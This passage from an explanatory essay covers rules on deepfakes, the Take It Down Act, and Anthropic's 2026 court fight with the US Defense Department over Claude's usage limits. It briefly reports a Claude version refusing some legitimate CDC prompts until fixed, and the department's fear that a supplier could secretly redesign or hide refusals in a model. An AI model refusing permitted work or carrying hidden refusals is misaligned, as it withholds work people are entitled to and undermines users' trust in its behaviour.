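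According to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment firms in 2025 to actively look for sellers of tools and content for non-consensual deepfakes and refuse to serve them. This makes sense for a site that only makes fake nudes of people, since the public loses almost nothing if payment firms cut it off. It makes less sense for a site like Civitai, where payment firms also forced the removal of lawful pictures of hypnosis. Officials could not easily have banned those pictures themselves, but a payment firm worried about attorneys general may force a site to remove such material.

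Payment firms and app stores could be more precise than they have been. Apple could have told xAI to disable photo editing in the iPhone app and left the rest of Grok alone. Before cutting off a site, a processor could name the rule it has broken, give it 30 days to comply, and have a second person review the decision. Civitai Green suggests that a payment firm will serve the lawful part of a business if someone separates it from the rest, though in this case the separation also excluded lawful sexual content.

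### The Take It Down Act

Since May 2026, American victims have had a more direct remedy. They can ask a website or app where users post their own content to remove an intimate image of them published without their consent, and the platform must delete it and any identical copies it knows of within 48 hours of a valid request. This requirement is part of the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act also made it a crime to knowingly publish such images, whether real or AI-made.

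The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty and takes complaints about platforms that ignore it. A platform can face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) also tells platforms to make requests easy to track, for example by numbering each one.

The law applies to individual images, so a victim no longer has to rely on Apple threatening a whole app. On 5 January 2026, a woman on X replied "Immediately delete this" to a sexualised picture of herself. If someone posted a fake nude of her there today, X would have two days to remove it.

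The law would not have helped with everything Grok made. Its definition of an intimate image centres on nudity and sexual acts, so many of the bikini pictures would probably fall outside it. The removal duty also begins only once someone has published an image and the victim has found it. A nudify app that returns a picture privately to one user has published nothing, and an AI model of an actress's face is not an intimate image. Civitai cited the new law when it banned such models, but the law did not require the ban. Apart from the developers, app stores and payment firms are still the only companies likely to act against the tools themselves.

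The removal duty may also lead platforms to take down lawful images. Suppose a woman sells erotic photographs of herself, and a former partner poses as her and claims that someone posted them without her consent. The platform has 48 hours to decide. It risks a penalty if it wrongly leaves the photographs up, but the law protects it from liability if it removes them in good faith, so it will usually remove them. The law gives the woman no right to appeal.

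## Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department over permitted uses

In early 2026 the US Defense Department, an Anthropic customer that now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic would not permit two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that kill without a human making the decision.

### Two limits in a contract

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The usage policy for military work was looser than the public one, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited the two disputed uses.

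Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. Once it had delivered a model, it could not read the department's prompts, change the model or switch it off. If an official had broken the rules, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak. Anthropic can see far more of what the bank trainer types than it could see of the department's use.

In autumn 2025 the US Defense Department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

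### From an ultimatum to a ban

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it three days to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. The second threat implied that the military needed a product the first treated as too dangerous to use.

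Amodei refused on 26 February. In its public statement, Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, but said that AI could undermine democratic values in a few cases and that the technology could not safely handle some uses.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments that relied on them six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The government had never before publicly given an American company this designation, according to CGTN (2026).

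On 2 March Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Amodei, wrote the memo that justified the designation, calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here". Hegseth's formal decision reached Anthropic the same day.

### Two laws and two courts

The department relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged its use of each in a different court on 9 March.

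| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Blocked the government's measures while the case continued |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | District court, California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the designation under the second law, 2–1 |

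In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no notice or chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which is the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system.

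Michael's four-page memo was the only analysis behind the designation. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. By August the government no longer defended that claim. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's model, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

In Washington, Anthropic made similar constitutional claims and argued that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority disagreed. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think Anthropic met the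 act's definition. Frazier (2026, *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although Congress had made clear that it had other threats in mind.

The fear that Anthropic might redesign Claude is more plausible than the fear that it might switch Claude off. Anthropic trains every new version, and nobody can fully inspect the result. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, apparently without ill intent, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But the department tests each version before using it, and any other supplier could hide a refusal in its model just as easily. Anthropic's open refusal is also weak evidence of a plan to cheat, since a company planning to cheat would have done better to sign the clause and keep quiet.

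The judges' politics only partly explain the results. President Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas's opinion. But George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson, who sided with Anthropic.

For now the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's judgment covers the wider measures, including the order to all federal agencies and the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

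On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by late November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

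### OpenAI's deal

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department hours after the break with Anthropic. Hegseth's January order applies to every AI contract, so OpenAI's presumably allows any lawful use. The agreement also reportedly includes a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff. His criticism is weak evidence about how the layer works, because Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI and he later apologised for the message in a company statement.

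A safety layer is generally software that checks prompts or replies and can block them. It could enforce a limit more effectively than Anthropic's contract, because nobody would have to discover a breach first, but that depends on who controls it. The layer does little to restrain the department if the department can switch it off, but if only OpenAI can do so, OpenAI has more of a veto than Anthropic ever had.

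Some OpenAI employees were uneasy about how the government had treated Anthropic, their competitor. Acting in a personal capacity, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The government's argument

The government's main argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, Congress can forbid a use, and courts can stop an unlawful one, but voters cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. After the April ruling, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

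A company can also change the limits it sets, so the public cannot rely on them. On 25 February, during the dispute, Anthropic weakened its safety policy by dropping a pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, according to Just Security.

There is also a practical argument against limits set by suppliers. Michael said that Anthropic had offered in December 2025 to consider exceptions to its limits if the department called in real time. A warship's crew with seconds to decide whether software may fire at incoming missiles would not want to call Anthropic first. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that commanders face too much uncertainty when the supplier of an essential technology reserves control over lawful uses. The uncertainty would grow if the department bought from ten suppliers, each with a different list of forbidden uses.

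These are good reasons for the department to buy from someone else. Lin held that it was free to do so, and Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. But these reasons don't justify barring a defence contractor from using Claude to write its advertisements, because that use would give Anthropic no say over any weapon.

The courts are also a weaker safeguard than claimed. Government lawyers are the first to decide whether a secret surveillance programme is lawful, and the people under surveillance seldom know enough to sue.

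Reversing the politics is one way to test the argument. Suppose a Democratic president wants to use a company's model to search Americans' records for illegal gun purchases. The company's conservative owners refuse, and the president bars every military contractor from doing business with them. Many of Hegseth's supporters would call that an abuse of power, though they might still accept that an elected president decides which software the government buys. The argument for letting the president choose is therefore persuasive whichever party is in office, but the argument for punishing a supplier that refuses is not.

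### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's simplest claim is that a seller may turn down work. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the judges the department could choose not to buy Claude if the model didn't meet its needs. On this view, Anthropic's refusal doesn't stop the department from buying elsewhere, and Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers. The claim would be weaker if one company's model were far better than the rest, or if all the leading developers refused together.

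The second claim is that Anthropic knows its product's limits. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a company that knows its product is unreliable for some use ought to say so. However, the department can test today's models itself, and Amodei's statement may stop being true as models improve. Technical knowledge also does not settle how much risk is acceptable, since an officer under attack may reasonably prefer an unreliable defence to none.

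The third claim is Amodei's argument that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency could lawfully buy the location records of millions of phones. Its staff could never read them all, but a model could, and it could list everyone who attended a protest. Every step might be legal, although the legislators who allowed the purchase may not have foreseen the result. This is a good reason for a company to decline the work, but it does not entitle the company to decide the matter for the country. Anthropic's refusal also could not stop the department from using another model.

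If the gun owners' company made the same three claims, its right to decline would be as strong as Anthropic's. Its technical claim would be convincing only if the company could show that the model often mistook lawful buyers for criminals. The claim about outdated law would be the hardest to judge, because opponents of almost any policy can say that legislators never foresaw what software could do. People who would reject that claim from the gun owners' company should be cautious about accepting it from Anthropic on principle alone. They would need to compare how each use of the model would affect the people in the records.

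Anthropic's supporters can test their view by imagining the same dispute under a president they trust. If Claude is too unreliable to kill without human control under Trump, it would be just as unreliable under that president.

### How a government can rewrite a private rule by buying

Hegseth's January order changed the rules for military AI without a vote in Congress. It set terms for what the department would buy, so a company that wanted to sell to the department had to drop any limits that conflicted with those terms. The order did not forbid companies to limit what their models do. Large customers often negotiate terms, and Anthropic had already dropped most of its own limits for the department.

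The pressure is much greater when the government also controls whom its suppliers may deal with. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most about $100 million a year. The company told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. Anthropic made that estimate as the plaintiff, but more than 100 business customers had contacted it in alarm. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

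Payment firms had put similar pressure on Civitai, though no president backed them. ICANN could refuse Ukraine's request more easily because it did not depend on Ukraine's business. Meta's settlement with Trump had already suggested that a company may pay to stay on good terms with the government that regulates it.

Punishing one supplier also influences the others. Before the ban, a senior official said the administration would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand", according to Scientific American. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the appeals ruling has increased uncertainty for contractors. A company with the same fear may drop a limit before anyone asks it to, so the public would never hear of a dispute.

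Anthropic did not give way to the government's buying power, partly because the government still wanted the company's products. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for finding security flaws, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using the model. A smaller supplier with an ordinary product could not have held out as easily.

Congress could settle the underlying questions by passing a law on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Such a law would bind the department whichever model it used, whereas Anthropic's two limits covered only the department's use of Claude.
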